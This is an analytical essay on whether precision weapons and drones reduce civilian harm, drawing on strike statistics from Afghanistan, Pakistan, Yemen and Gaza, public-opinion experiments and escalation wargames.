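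The 2017 battle for Raqqa, the Islamic State's capital in Syria, shows how much destruction many individually approved strikes can cause. A 2022 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported that the battle left an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable. RAND also examined the battle plan, in which local forces surrounded the city and the coalition supported them with aircraft and artillery instead of many ground troops of its own. Checking each target carefully could not undo the effects of that plan.

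### Compared with the bombing of cities

Supporters of guided weapons can fairly object that these comparisons set the standard too high, because air forces destroyed whole cities before they had guided weapons. Fenrick, a legal adviser to the prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, compared civilian deaths per ton of bombs across several campaigns, using older figures for all but the last.

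| Campaign | Tons of bombs | Civilian deaths | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940 | 40,885 | 23,002 | 0.56 |
| Dresden, February 1945 | 7,100 | 25,000 | 3.52 |
| Tokyo, March 9–10, 1945 | 1,655 | 83,793 | 50.33 |
| Osaka, March 13–14, 1945 | 1,732 | 3,988 | 2.30 |
| North Vietnam, December 1972 | 20,237 | 1,623 | 0.08 |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | 6,303 | 500 | 0.08 |

Bombing killed about 44 times as many civilians per ton of bombs in Dresden as in Yugoslavia, partly because the bombing of Yugoslavia was more accurate.

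But the table shows huge differences between raids with similar technology. American bombers attacked Tokyo and Osaka within a week of each other, with almost the same tonnage, but each ton killed about 22 times as many people in Tokyo as in Osaka. The rate for North Vietnam in 1972, when guided bombs were still new, was as low as the rate for Yugoslavia 27 years later. Fenrick concluded that the Americans had taken as much care to limit civilian deaths in North Vietnam as in Yugoslavia. Much of the fall in the rate since 1945 therefore seems to have come from a decision to stop attacking cities as such.

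Deaths per ton also do not reflect the benefit of needing fewer bombs for each target. NATO dropped less than a third as many tons on Yugoslavia as the Americans dropped in 1972, though its targets were also different.

Air attacks may also replace ground or naval attacks that would have killed more civilians. In an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Meilinger cites an estimate that ground and naval forces caused 75 percent of the civilian deaths in Vietnam, more than 440,000 people. If an air force can do with a few guided bombs what an army would have done with weeks of shelling, civilians may be much safer. This argument does not apply where the alternative was not to attack.

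### Which part of the harm accuracy controls

A fair test would require an air force to attack the same kinds of target with the same information and choose between guided and unguided bombs at random. No government is likely to run that experiment, but engineering figures give a rough idea of the result. If each target took about a fiftieth as many bombs as in the Vietnam era, all of the same size, and people were spread evenly around it, expected deaths would fall by up to 98 percent. The true fall could be even larger, because bombs that land close together do not each kill a new group of people. For a target that commanders would have bombed anyway, accuracy probably saves many lives.

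The fall in actual campaigns was much smaller or absent, because most of the remaining deaths had other causes. In July 1999 the Pentagon's deputy chief, John Hamre, gave Congress a breakdown of 30 incidents of unintended damage in the Kosovo war. In ten of them, the weapon damaged the intended target but also killed civilians. In three, someone had picked the wrong target. In another, the bombing of the Chinese embassy, planners had chosen the right target but placed it in the wrong building. Mechanical faults explained two, and officials had not yet explained the other 14. Better guidance might therefore have prevented at most 16 of the 30 incidents, and perhaps only two.

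The time available for a decision seems to matter more than small differences in accuracy. As Meilinger noted, few of the strikes that harmed civilians in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007 were planned, and Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes* found no planned strike that harmed civilians there in 2008. The planned and hurried strikes happened in the same war, but they differed in more than decision time, because planners could choose when and where to attack and troops under fire could not. Planning protected civilians less reliably in Iraq and Syria, where Khan found that strikes planned well in advance often killed civilians.

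The location of the fighting can change the death rate just as quickly. In the second half of 2007, American and NATO air strikes in Afghanistan killed 49 civilians, 16 percent of that year's total. Human Rights Watch says a main reason was that the fighting had moved to thinly populated mountains, though NATO had also changed its bombing policies.

Greater accuracy therefore reduces the deaths caused by misses and by using many bombs to be sure of a hit. It also makes smaller warheads and safer angles of attack practical, if commanders choose to use them. It doesn't determine who is at the aimpoint, how many people live within reach of the blast, or how many of their deaths a commander will accept.

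## Whether precise, low-risk weapons make the use of force more likely

Accurate weapons could reduce the harm from each strike and still raise total harm, if they lead governments to attack more often. Armed drones are the usual example, and two of their properties could make attacks more frequent. Their accuracy should spare bystanders, and their remote operation keeps the attacker's own people out of danger. With older weapons, attackers often had to choose between accuracy and safety. Walsh and Schulzke point out that a pilot who flies close to the target aims better but is easier to shoot down. Critics who say that drones make war too easy rarely separate these two properties.

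Drones lower a government's threshold for using force only if it would otherwise have held back, not if it would have sent a jet instead. Much of the research measures which weapon people prefer, which is easier to study than what a government would have done without the drone.

### Drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being secretary of defense and to choose between two proposed attacks. Each person made five such choices. They set each attack's features at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose an attack.

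| Feature of the attack | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | Drone | −1.4 points (not significant) |
| Ground troops | Drone | −7.3 points |
| Moderate risk of civilian casualties | Low risk | −4.0 points |
| High risk of civilian casualties | Low risk | −15.9 points |
| High chance of success | Low chance | +18.3 points |
| Aim of protecting oil shipments | Denying al Qaeda a haven | −10.9 points |

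When respondents had to choose between two attacks, it made almost no difference whether the aircraft had a pilot. They were less likely to choose an attack that used ground troops, and a high risk to civilians reduced their support about twice as much as ground troops did. These choices don't show whether respondents would have preferred to launch neither attack. But respondents also rated each attack separately, and in those ratings a high risk to civilians again mattered about twice as much as the use of ground troops.

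Another experiment came closer to the question of whether to attack at all. Walsh and Schulzke surveyed 1,000 people from a representative panel and 1,202 from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Respondents read a news story about a US plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then said how strongly they supported the attack. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the most supportive answer were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. If half the people who read about drones had given that answer, about 42 percent of those who read about paratroopers would have. Support for drones and crewed aircraft was again about the same.

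The respondents also expected more American deaths if paratroopers attacked, but they thought all three methods were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. The advantage of drones over troops therefore seems to come from remoteness. Americans apparently think of all air attacks as safe for the attacker, after decades in which their enemies could rarely shoot down aircraft. If so, air power already provided most of the political benefit of remoteness before armed drones existed.

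Even this modest advantage may not come from the weapon. People who read that the government has chosen drones may guess at details the story leaves out, such as how dangerous the conflict would be for soldiers on the ground. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated and extended the design in three experiments, but told participants that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack then no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

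This result deserves some weight, partly because Walsh was revising his own earlier finding, but it is not conclusive. The weather could have affected answers in another way. If storms have grounded the drones, troops may look like the only option, and people may accept a risk they would otherwise reject. Real governments also choose weapons for strategic reasons, and voters draw conclusions from the choice. Announcing drone strikes could therefore still win more support than announcing a ground raid, even if the drone itself is not the reason.

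### A test of the moral hazard argument

If remoteness makes people careless about using force, they should support a drone strike even when another solution exists. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about Iraqi troops defending a bridge against militants. Some of the 1,147 respondents in the analysis read that the alternatives to an American attack were likely to work, and the rest read that they were unlikely to. The attack again involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops.

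The researchers estimate that good alternatives lowered the odds of a more supportive answer by about 49 percent for drones, 37 percent for crewed aircraft and 55 percent for ground troops. They conclude that drones do not create a moral hazard among the American public.

The experiment rules out the extreme version of the argument, in which people stop caring about alternatives once their own side is safe. Alternatives might still matter a good deal less for drones than for troops, because with fewer than 400 people reading about each weapon, the true reduction for drones could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 65 percent. The experiment also did not test whether drones make people less patient with diplomacy. The alternatives in the story were to drop weapons to the Iraqi soldiers or fly in Iraqi reinforcements, which would have kept Americans out of the fight without ending it.

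In a further experiment covering four kinds of mission, roughly 20 to 40 percent of respondents did not want to use drones, even though no American would be at risk. Some people evidently oppose an attack for reasons other than the risk to Americans.

### What accuracy does to public tolerance

Respondents in one experiment did not assume that drones would spare civilians, but they were more supportive of a strike when told that it would. *Public Opinion on the Use of Force* (Wakeman, 2012) describes the online experiment, in which Walsh asked 1,248 Americans about planned strikes on training camps in Yemen. One group read about a drone strike that would probably succeed without killing any civilians or American troops. The others read about a drone strike that would kill civilians, a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, or a raid in which about 25 Americans would die. The prospect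 of civilian deaths reduced support more than the prospect of American deaths or failure did.

Poll questions can produce the same effect. Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* reports a 2014 study by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, in which 52 percent of people approved of drone strikes on terrorists when asked a plain question. Approval fell to 27 percent when the question added that such strikes often caused civilian casualties, perhaps more than the government reported. It was 29 percent for another version, which suggested that the government might be defining "terrorists" too broadly.

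Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that accuracy also makes people less willing to forgive civilian deaths. They can blame the wind when a crude bomb drifts off course, but when an operator has watched the target on video for hours, they can easily imagine that someone could have called off the strike. People who had read about precise weapons were less tolerant of civilian deaths than people who had read about other weapons, although everyone read about the same outcome.

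Walsh and Schulzke describe in detail what appears to be the same experiment, which they ran with 731 people in 2013. It is especially useful because it varied accuracy and the presence of a crew separately. Respondents read about a planned attack on insurgents in Pakistan and said whether they approved. They then learned that the attack had killed both the insurgents and nearby civilians. The compensation figures below are approximate because they are converted from average answers on a scale.

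| Weapon in the story | Civilians among the dead in similar attacks | Disapproval beforehand (1 to 4) | Change in satisfaction afterwards (5-point scale) | Compensation per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3% | 2.36 | −0.63 | $30,300 |
| Crewed aircraft, accurate missiles | 3% | 2.32 | −0.59 | $26,600 |
| Crewed aircraft, bombs | 35% | 3.01 | +0.09 | $27,700 |
| Crewed aircraft, bombs | 50% | 3.14 | +0.09 | $27,300 |

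Before the attack, accuracy made people noticeably more willing to approve it, but removing the aircraft's crew had no effect on approval. The crew were already out of range of the insurgents' weapons, so removing them barely reduced the danger. After the attack, satisfaction fell only among people who had expected it to be precise, but they may have started out more satisfied, so they did not necessarily end up less satisfied than the others. People also offered victims' families less compensation when Americans had been in the aircraft, even though those Americans had faced almost no danger.

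A leader who promises a clean strike therefore gets more support at first, but can lose it by failing to keep the promise. If voters punish leaders for breaking such promises, accuracy could in time make leaders more cautious, but only when voters learn of the unintended deaths.

People also expect the military to use the accuracy it has. In another experiment, with 1,713 participants, some read that drones would strike only when operators were confident that no civilians were nearby. Others read that the drones would attack people who merely looked like insurgents, such as men of military age. Among those whose stories did not mention the law, the looser targeting cut the odds of a more supportive answer by about 70 percent. Learning that the insurgents had never threatened the United States cut those odds by only about 40 percent. Support also fell when Walsh and Schulzke told people that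 the strikes would violate international law, but telling them that the strikes *might* violate it had no consistent effect.

A weapon's reputation can affect public support for a strike, apart from the strike's expected effects. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023, asking them to choose between strikes that varied in weapon, expected civilian casualties and effectiveness. Casualties influenced their choices most. With casualties held constant, they preferred cyberattacks, then conventional strikes, then cluster munitions, and then chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often chose a weapon they liked over a disliked one that would kill fewer people. A reputation for cleanness could therefore win support for a strike expected to do more harm.

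There is good evidence that Americans prefer attacks that spare civilians and prefer air attacks to sending troops. There is only weak evidence that drones make the public more willing to support force than crewed aircraft already did. All these experiments used short, invented scenarios and American respondents, and none could measure how people react after months of real strikes.

### How leaders respond when a machine is lost

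Public opinion affects war mainly through the leaders who order it, but those leaders can ignore public opinion and have their own reasons for liking drones. In a 2013 speech quoted by Just Security, President Obama said that the precision and secrecy of drone strikes could shield a government from the scrutiny that sending troops invites, and could lead a president to see such strikes as "a cure-all for terrorism". His administration also interpreted the War Powers Resolution in a way that removed a legal obstacle to using force remotely.

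*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites a 2017 study by Macdonald and Schneider, which found that American presidents, too, were more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. It cites a similar finding for national security officials. But this is a preference between weapons, and a president who always picks the drone might still order the same number of attacks.

Lin-Greenberg studied how military planners respond when an enemy shoots down a drone. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a neighbouring ally. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

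All three teams that lost the crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the probability that those three would all have had the crewed aircraft was 1 in 35. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even with so few teams.

The discussions help explain the difference. Members of the drone teams made jokes, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. The teams whose scenario included dead crew members felt they had to respond in kind, and two of the three planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

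In the games, four people died in the crewed aircraft case and none in the drone case, so the results cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the aircraft type. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers favoured a stronger response for the crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot survived.

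Some real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia took no visible action over the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, far more than the crewed MC-12's $17 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes. The absence of a crew seems to have mattered more than the drone's price.

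The same indifference to losing a machine makes leaders more willing to send it and less inclined to retaliate for it. For a single kind of mission, the expected number of escalations after a shootdown is

missions × chance of a shootdown × chance that a shootdown leads to strikes

Drones raise the number of missions and lower the chance of strikes afterwards. They may also raise the chance of a shootdown, since players in another of Lin-Greenberg's games were more willing to fire on a drone. The table uses invented numbers.

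| | Missions | Chance of a shootdown | Chance of strikes afterwards | Expected escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 100 | 1% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Drones | 300 | 2% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Drones, flown far more often | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 1.0 |

Drones could make confrontations more frequent but wars rarer, as long as the number of missions does not grow too much. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg calling drone incidents "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that they let states clash without moving on to wider military action.

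This restraint applies only to the side that loses the drone. The aircraft in the games were unarmed, and nobody on the ground died. If a drone kills people, their government or their comrades have as much reason to retaliate as after an attack by a jet. Using drones can keep a crisis between two states from getting worse and still make it easier to bomb people who cannot shoot back.

There is fairly strong evidence that U.S. leaders send drones more readily than crewed aircraft and react more mildly to losing them. It is much less clear how many of those drone missions would not have been flown if only crewed aircraft had been available.

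### Wars that might not have happened

The National Interest's *America's Ultimate Weapon of War* (2014) argues that precise weapons made entire military campaigns possible. In the 1999 Kosovo war, they let NATO strike Serbian forces and infrastructure without killing enormous numbers of civilians, and the article says NATO would probably not have intervened otherwise. It adds that the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia might not have happened without precise weapons.

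The article also describes a method of war in which special forces and accurate air strikes support local fighters. The United States used it to topple the Taliban in 2001 and used it again in Libya in 2011. A president who can overthrow a government this way does not have to ask voters to accept a large invasion.

To test these claims, researchers would need to know what the same governments would have done without the weapons, which a list of past wars cannot show. Records of the attacks that leaders considered and rejected, with their reasons, would help, but governments keep most of these secret.

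Comparing the use of force before and after precise weapons doesn't separate their effect from that of the Soviet collapse, because the Gulf War and the collapse came in the same year. The National Interest concedes that the collapse made intervention easier, and suggests that it may also have created more disorder for the United States to respond to. It still maintains that few analysts would have predicted air campaigns in six countries, some at the same time, from the end of the Cold War alone. This is a reasonable impression, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

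Comparisons between countries are no easier to interpret. Many American allies that also benefited from the Soviet collapse were slow to build their own precision forces and have fought fewer wars. But Walsh and Schulzke observe that the countries that fight most often and face the clearest threats have invested most in drones. Frequent fighting may therefore lead countries to acquire these weapons, rather than result from having them.

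The attacks of September 11, 2001, make the more recent cases harder to interpret. The United States would almost certainly have attacked Afghanistan that autumn with whatever weapons it had. Large shares of respondents in Walsh and Schulzke's Yemen experiment supported striking al Qaeda even when paratroopers had to do it. In 2003 the United States sent a large ground force into Iraq, so its leaders had clearly accepted the risk of losing soldiers. Accurate weapons changed how both wars began, but they do not explain well why the United States went to war.

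In one case, the lack of a suitable weapon seems to have helped prevent an attack. In 2000 the CIA was flying unarmed Predator drones over Afghanistan to find Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda, and guide a cruise missile to him. A drone found a man who matched his description, but nobody gave the order to fire. The missile would have had to travel hundreds of miles, and in that time the man could have left or bystanders could have arrived. According to Walsh and Schulzke, this difficulty led the CIA to seek permission to arm the drones. The first attempt to kill someone with an armed Predator came on October 7, 2001, less than four weeks after the September 11 attacks. By then the United States had a much stronger motive as well as a new weapon, so even this case cannot show how often it would have used armed drones in peacetime.

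Kosovo avoids this difficulty because the war came before 2001 and was not an urgent act of self-defence. Even the relatively small number of civilian deaths strained the commitment of several NATO members, which suggests that they would not have tolerated a much bloodier campaign. Accuracy probably mattered more there than remoteness, since crewed aircraft did most of the bombing. Pilot safety was also a concern. When the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down over Bosnia in 1995, his six days in hiding and his rescue became a major media event, while a Predator lost there that August attracted much less attention.

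The argument that remote weapons make the use of force more likely is strongest in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States was not officially at war and sending troops would have been hard to justify. But the alternative to a drone strike was sometimes another kind of force. The United States had fired cruise missiles at al Qaeda in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, and Pakistan authorised the first American drone strike on its territory in 2004, after its own ground forces had failed to take control of the area. Some later drone strikes may have replaced missiles, raids or Pakistani offensives, while others were additional uses of force. The many strikes on low-ranking suspects are the most likely to have been additional, because few of those targets would have justified risking a pilot or a team of soldiers.

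The historical record therefore suggests that precise, low-risk weapons probably lowered the threshold for using force in much of the drone campaign, and plausibly did so in Kosovo. It doesn't support any estimate of how many wars or deaths precise weapons added.

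## What happens when the weapons stay the same and the rules change

American and allied aircraft over Afghanistan relied mainly on guided weapons in both 2008 and 2020. Between those years, American leaders tightened the rules for air strikes and then loosened them. The UN counted civilian deaths and the US Air Force counted the weapons, so their figures show roughly how deaths changed with the rules while accuracy stayed about the same.

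Nearly all the civilian deaths from these strikes were unintended, because the crews were trying to kill fighters. But in Yemen and Ukraine, there is evidence that attackers wanted civilians to suffer, and that kind of harm needs a separate explanation.

### Tighter rules in Afghanistan from 2009

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, told his forces to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops under fire from a compound were supposed to pull back, if they could do so safely, instead of calling in an air strike.

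According to the UN, air strikes killed 552 civilians in 2008 and 171 in 2010. The number of weapons hardly changed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Operations in Afghanistan* gives 5,051 for 2008, and *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics*, from AFCENT, the Air Force command for the region, gives 5,100 for 2010. In the identity H = N × h, N stayed level and h fell by about 69 percent, from 10.9 civilian deaths per 100 weapons to 3.4. Neither the UN nor the Air Force publishes this rate, which is the UN's death count divided by the number of weapons.

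The monthly figures make it less likely that civilian deaths fell because air power was used less in 2010. In the first half of the year, aircraft released 1,439 weapons, 31 percent fewer than in the first half of 2009. President Obama then replaced McChrystal with David Petraeus, who kept the main limits on bombing houses but used air power much more. Aircraft released 3,661 weapons in the second half of the year, including 1,043 in October alone. Even so, air strikes killed fewer than half as many civilians in 2010 as in 2009, when they killed 359.

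Capability also increased somewhat. AFCENT lists 16,193 surveillance sorties in 2008 and 28,747 in 2010, so crews and commanders could watch more targets for longer before deciding to fire. Better information could explain part of the fall in the death rate. But surveillance sorties rose by another third in 2011, to 38,198, and the death rate stayed about the same, at 3.5 civilians per 100 weapons (187 deaths from 5,411 weapons). The number of foreign troops also grew sharply from 2008 to 2010, which changed where and how the war was fought.

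Restraint put soldiers at greater risk. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, a study of drone strikes, recount that McChrystal introduced an award for "courageous restraint". They write that it saved civilians but led to more American casualties, and soon failed for that reason. Many officers opposed rules that limited how they could protect their own troops.

### Looser rules from 2017

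In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for airstrikes in Afghanistan. Until then, aircraft could generally attack the Taliban only when fighters were close to American or Afghan troops. Defense Secretary James Mattis told lawmakers that the restrictions "that did not allow us to employ the air power fully" were gone, according to Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose*.

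Crawford (2020), in *Afghanistan’s Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, blames this change for what followed. Between 2016 and 2019, the number of civilians killed each year by American-led air strikes rose by 330 percent, from 127 to 546. Over the same period, the number of weapons released rose from 1,337 to 7,423. The change in deaths therefore splits into

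4.3 ≈ 5.6 × 0.77

where 5.6 is the growth in the number of weapons and 0.77 is the change in deaths per weapon. On this comparison, the whole increase came from using more weapons. Each weapon killed fewer civilians on average than before, and if the 2016 rate had continued, about 705 civilians would have died in 2019.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 2016 as the starting point.

| Year | Rules | Weapons | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 weapons |
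|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Before McChrystal's order | 5,051 | 552 | 10.9 |
| 2009 | Tightened in July | 4,147 | 359 | 8.7 |
| 2010 | Tight | 5,100 | 171 | 3.4 |
| 2015 | Tight | 947 | 103 | 10.9 |
| 2016 | Tight | 1,337 | 127 | 9.5 |
| 2017 | Loosened during the year | 4,361 | 154 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | Loose | 7,362 | 393 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | Loose | 7,423 | 546 | 7.4 |

In 2017 the number of weapons more than tripled, but deaths rose by only a fifth. By 2019, deaths were 3.5 times their 2017 level. The rise in deaths per weapon (a factor of 2.1) contributed more to this than the rise in the number of weapons (a factor of 1.7). Between 2018 and 2019, deaths rose by 39 percent while the number of weapons rose by less than 1 percent.

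The rates for 2015 and 2016 are also unstable because there were so few strikes. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for over an hour and killed 42 people. A military investigation, described by ProPublica, found that human and technical errors led the crew to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target. Without that attack, the rate for 2015 would have been 6.4 instead of 10.9.

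Tight rules may have gone with a high death rate in those years because they affected the mix of strikes. If aircraft may fire only when the enemy is close to friendly troops, most strikes will be hurried ones in the middle of a fight, the kind that most often harmed civilians in 2006 and 2007. Looser rules add attacks on camps and depots, which crews can plan in advance, so the average death rate falls even though the hurried strikes are no less dangerous. This would explain the low rate in 2017 but not the rise that followed. By 2019 commanders may have been accepting more risk to civilians, or the fighting may have moved to more crowded places, and the annual totals cannot show which.

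The Afghan record is therefore much stronger evidence that looser rules increased the number of strikes than that they made each strike more harmful. Total deaths clearly rose from any of these starting years.

In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban, and American strikes declined (The Diplomat, 2020). The weapons were as good as before, but the American government now wanted to leave. Total civilian deaths from air strikes fell that year, but the Afghan Air Force took over some of the bombing, and the deaths it caused rose. According to Crawford's figures, reported by AFP (2020), it killed 86 civilians in the first six months of 2020 and 70 in the next three, an increase from about 14 a month to 23.

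### Disputed counts and changing aims

The US military counted 97 civilians killed by its strikes in Afghanistan in 2019, less than a fifth of the UN's figure. The military's count gives a rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 weapons, compared with 7.4 using the UN's. The trends would still hold if the military missed the same share of deaths every year, but nobody has shown that it did.

Outside groups found similar gaps in other wars. For the first half of 2019, the monitoring group Airwars estimated that the American-led coalition had killed 416 to 1,030 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while the Pentagon reported 22, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2020). The Pentagon's total for all its wars that year was 132. Khan's reporting from bombed sites in Iraq also found far more deaths than the military had recorded. The UN's figure for Afghanistan is therefore probably closer to the truth.

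In a statement quoted in *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020), the military called Crawford's paper "one-sided" and objected that it relied on disputed data and ignored civilians harmed by the Taliban and the Islamic State. The Taliban did cause the most civilian casualties, as Clark notes in *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes*, her review of the UN's report for 2018, but that does not affect how many people American aircraft killed or why the number grew.

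Weapon counts are also a poor basis for comparison because they ignore size. In April 2017 American forces dropped the "Mother of All Bombs", one of the largest non-nuclear bombs ever built, on Islamic State fighters, and it counts as one weapon, just like a small missile. Strikes by aircraft outside the air commander's control, such as Army helicopters, could also add to the death count without adding to the weapon count.

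Other things also changed along with the rules. By 2019 the United States had far fewer soldiers in Afghanistan than in 2010, and Crawford links the looser rules to this reduction in ground troops. Aircraft may have been doing work that soldiers had done before, and soldiers would also have killed some civilians. Mother Jones describes a strategy of accepting more bloodshed to put pressure on Taliban negotiators. If so, the government first decided that it wanted more bombing, then changed the rules to carry out that decision. Under stricter rules, it might have found other ways to apply pressure, so it is hard to say how many deaths the looser rules caused.

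### A stricter standard in Pakistan

In the American drone campaign in Pakistan, officials at first needed "reasonable certainty" about a strike, which allowed for some civilian deaths. In May 2013 President Obama announced a standard of "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. Officials also had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target, the target had to be a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

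The stricter standard made it harder to attack people based on their behavior, because analysts had to establish who the target was. In the early years, the Americans had sometimes struck groups of young men for activity such as doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp.

Officials told Raman and colleagues that the stricter standard was in use well before the speech, and the researchers date the change to July 2011. They took the midpoint of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's high and low estimates for each strike.

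| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilians killed | 607 | 90 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Civilian deaths per month fell by 86 percent. Strikes became less frequent, but most of the fall came from fewer deaths per strike, unlike in Afghanistan after 2016. Civilian deaths almost stopped after the speech itself. The journalist Owen Bennett-Jones cites the Bureau's estimates of 416 to 953 civilians killed in 371 strikes before the speech, and 0 to 6 killed in 42 strikes after it.

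A difference between the averages before and after the rule could reflect a gradual improvement that began long before it. Raman and colleagues therefore drew one trend line through the months before July 2011 and another through the months after it, and measured the gap between the lines at that date. They estimate that civilian deaths dropped suddenly by about 12 a month, or about two per strike.

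The statistical evidence for a sudden drop is fairly weak. If the rule had done nothing, a gap in monthly deaths at least this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time by the study's most cautious calculation. With a wider window of four years on each side, the estimated gap is smaller and the figure is 14 percent. The researchers chose the date partly by searching the data for the point where the trend changed most. Choosing a date that way makes the gap look more impressive, although interviews with officials pointed to the same period.

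Other changes could also have protected civilians. The Americans had already killed many of the most important militants. The survivors may have learned to avoid crowds, or the Americans may have felt less need to hurry. Drones and missiles were also improving. Raman and colleagues reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of fighters killed changed abruptly in July 2011, which is evidence against a sudden change in the targets. They add that better technology had not prevented civilian deaths while the looser standard was in force.

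One estimate is that the rule saved 320 civilians in Pakistan. It assumes that each later strike would otherwise have killed as many civilians as earlier strikes under Obama. That attributes the whole improvement to the rule, so 320 is better read as an upper estimate.

A strict standard also had relatively few drawbacks in Pakistan, because few American soldiers on the ground depended on the strikes. Lushenko, an army officer and researcher, argues for using it in declared war zones, but he accepts that commanders there may have to weigh their soldiers' safety against that of civilians.

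### Yemen under outside scrutiny

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched more than 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022. Bales and Mutschler, who theorize that political institutions produce restraint, use the Yemen Data Project's records of these raids. Over a third of the raids hit civilian sites, at most 28 percent are known to have hit military targets, and the targets of the other 39 percent could not be identified. Of the raids with a known target, more than half hit civilian sites.

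These figures mix accidental with deliberate harm. A bomb that hits a market may have missed a barracks, or it may have been aimed at a fighter shopping there or at the market itself. Bales and Mutschler think the attacks on civilian sites were a strategy to make life unbearable in areas held by the Houthis, noting that the coalition hit such sites only in those areas. The location of the strikes is weak evidence on its own, since an air force would bomb enemy territory whatever its intentions. The repeated attacks on wells, farms and fishing boats are stronger evidence, because most of these have little military use. The coalition denied targeting civilians, and its own investigators cleared most of the strikes they examined.

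The coalition flew similar aircraft with similar bombs throughout, so its weapons do not explain the changes in harm to civilians. That harm declined after Khashoggi's murder in October 2018 and rose again after the UN Human Rights Council ended its Yemen investigation in October 2021. The timing suggests that outside attention mattered, but a ceasefire for the port city of Hodeidah came only two months after the murder, so part of the decline may have been unrelated to that attention.

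Scrutiny could have reduced either deliberate or accidental harm. Leaders who feared losing American weapons may have called off deliberate attacks on civilian sites, or they may have told crews to take more care near such sites. The first would be a change in what leaders intended, so it would not show that outside pressure reduces accidents.

### Higher limits in Gaza

Israel used many guided bombs in Gaza but set loose limits on civilian deaths. *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* (Seyler, 2023) describes an American intelligence assessment that 55 to 60 percent of the munitions Israeli aircraft had dropped by mid-December 2023 were guided. That share was far above the 35 percent in Kosovo, but nearly all the bombs the American-led coalition dropped on the Islamic State's cities were guided. The coalition's record casts doubt on a claim that Steve Ganyard, a former Marine pilot,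 made to ABC News that no country had used a higher share than Israel in urban warfare.

By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 18,000 dead, without separating civilians from fighters. The unguided bombs may account for some of the civilian deaths, though American officials said Israeli pilots made them more accurate by diving towards the target.

The limits on civilian deaths had also changed. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack on October 7, 2023, allowed mid-ranking Israeli officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had often been zero and only rarely ten or more. For a few senior Hamas commanders, the military approved strikes it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces had followed the law.

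A higher limit of this kind raises both the number of strikes and the average harm per strike, because the newly permitted attacks are the ones that planners expect to kill the most bystanders. In Afghanistan, the loosened rule was about when aircraft could attack at all, and many of the strikes it added may have been far from any civilians. Loosening the rules can therefore raise or lower the average harm per strike, depending on which rule changes.

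Crowding made the higher limit especially harmful. *Targeting in an Urban Environment* (2024), a Lieber Institute article by military lawyers at West Point, put Gaza's population density at about 21,000 people per square mile (8,100 per square kilometre). If people were spread evenly in the open, about 31 would be within the 35-metre lethal radius of a 2,000-pound bomb.

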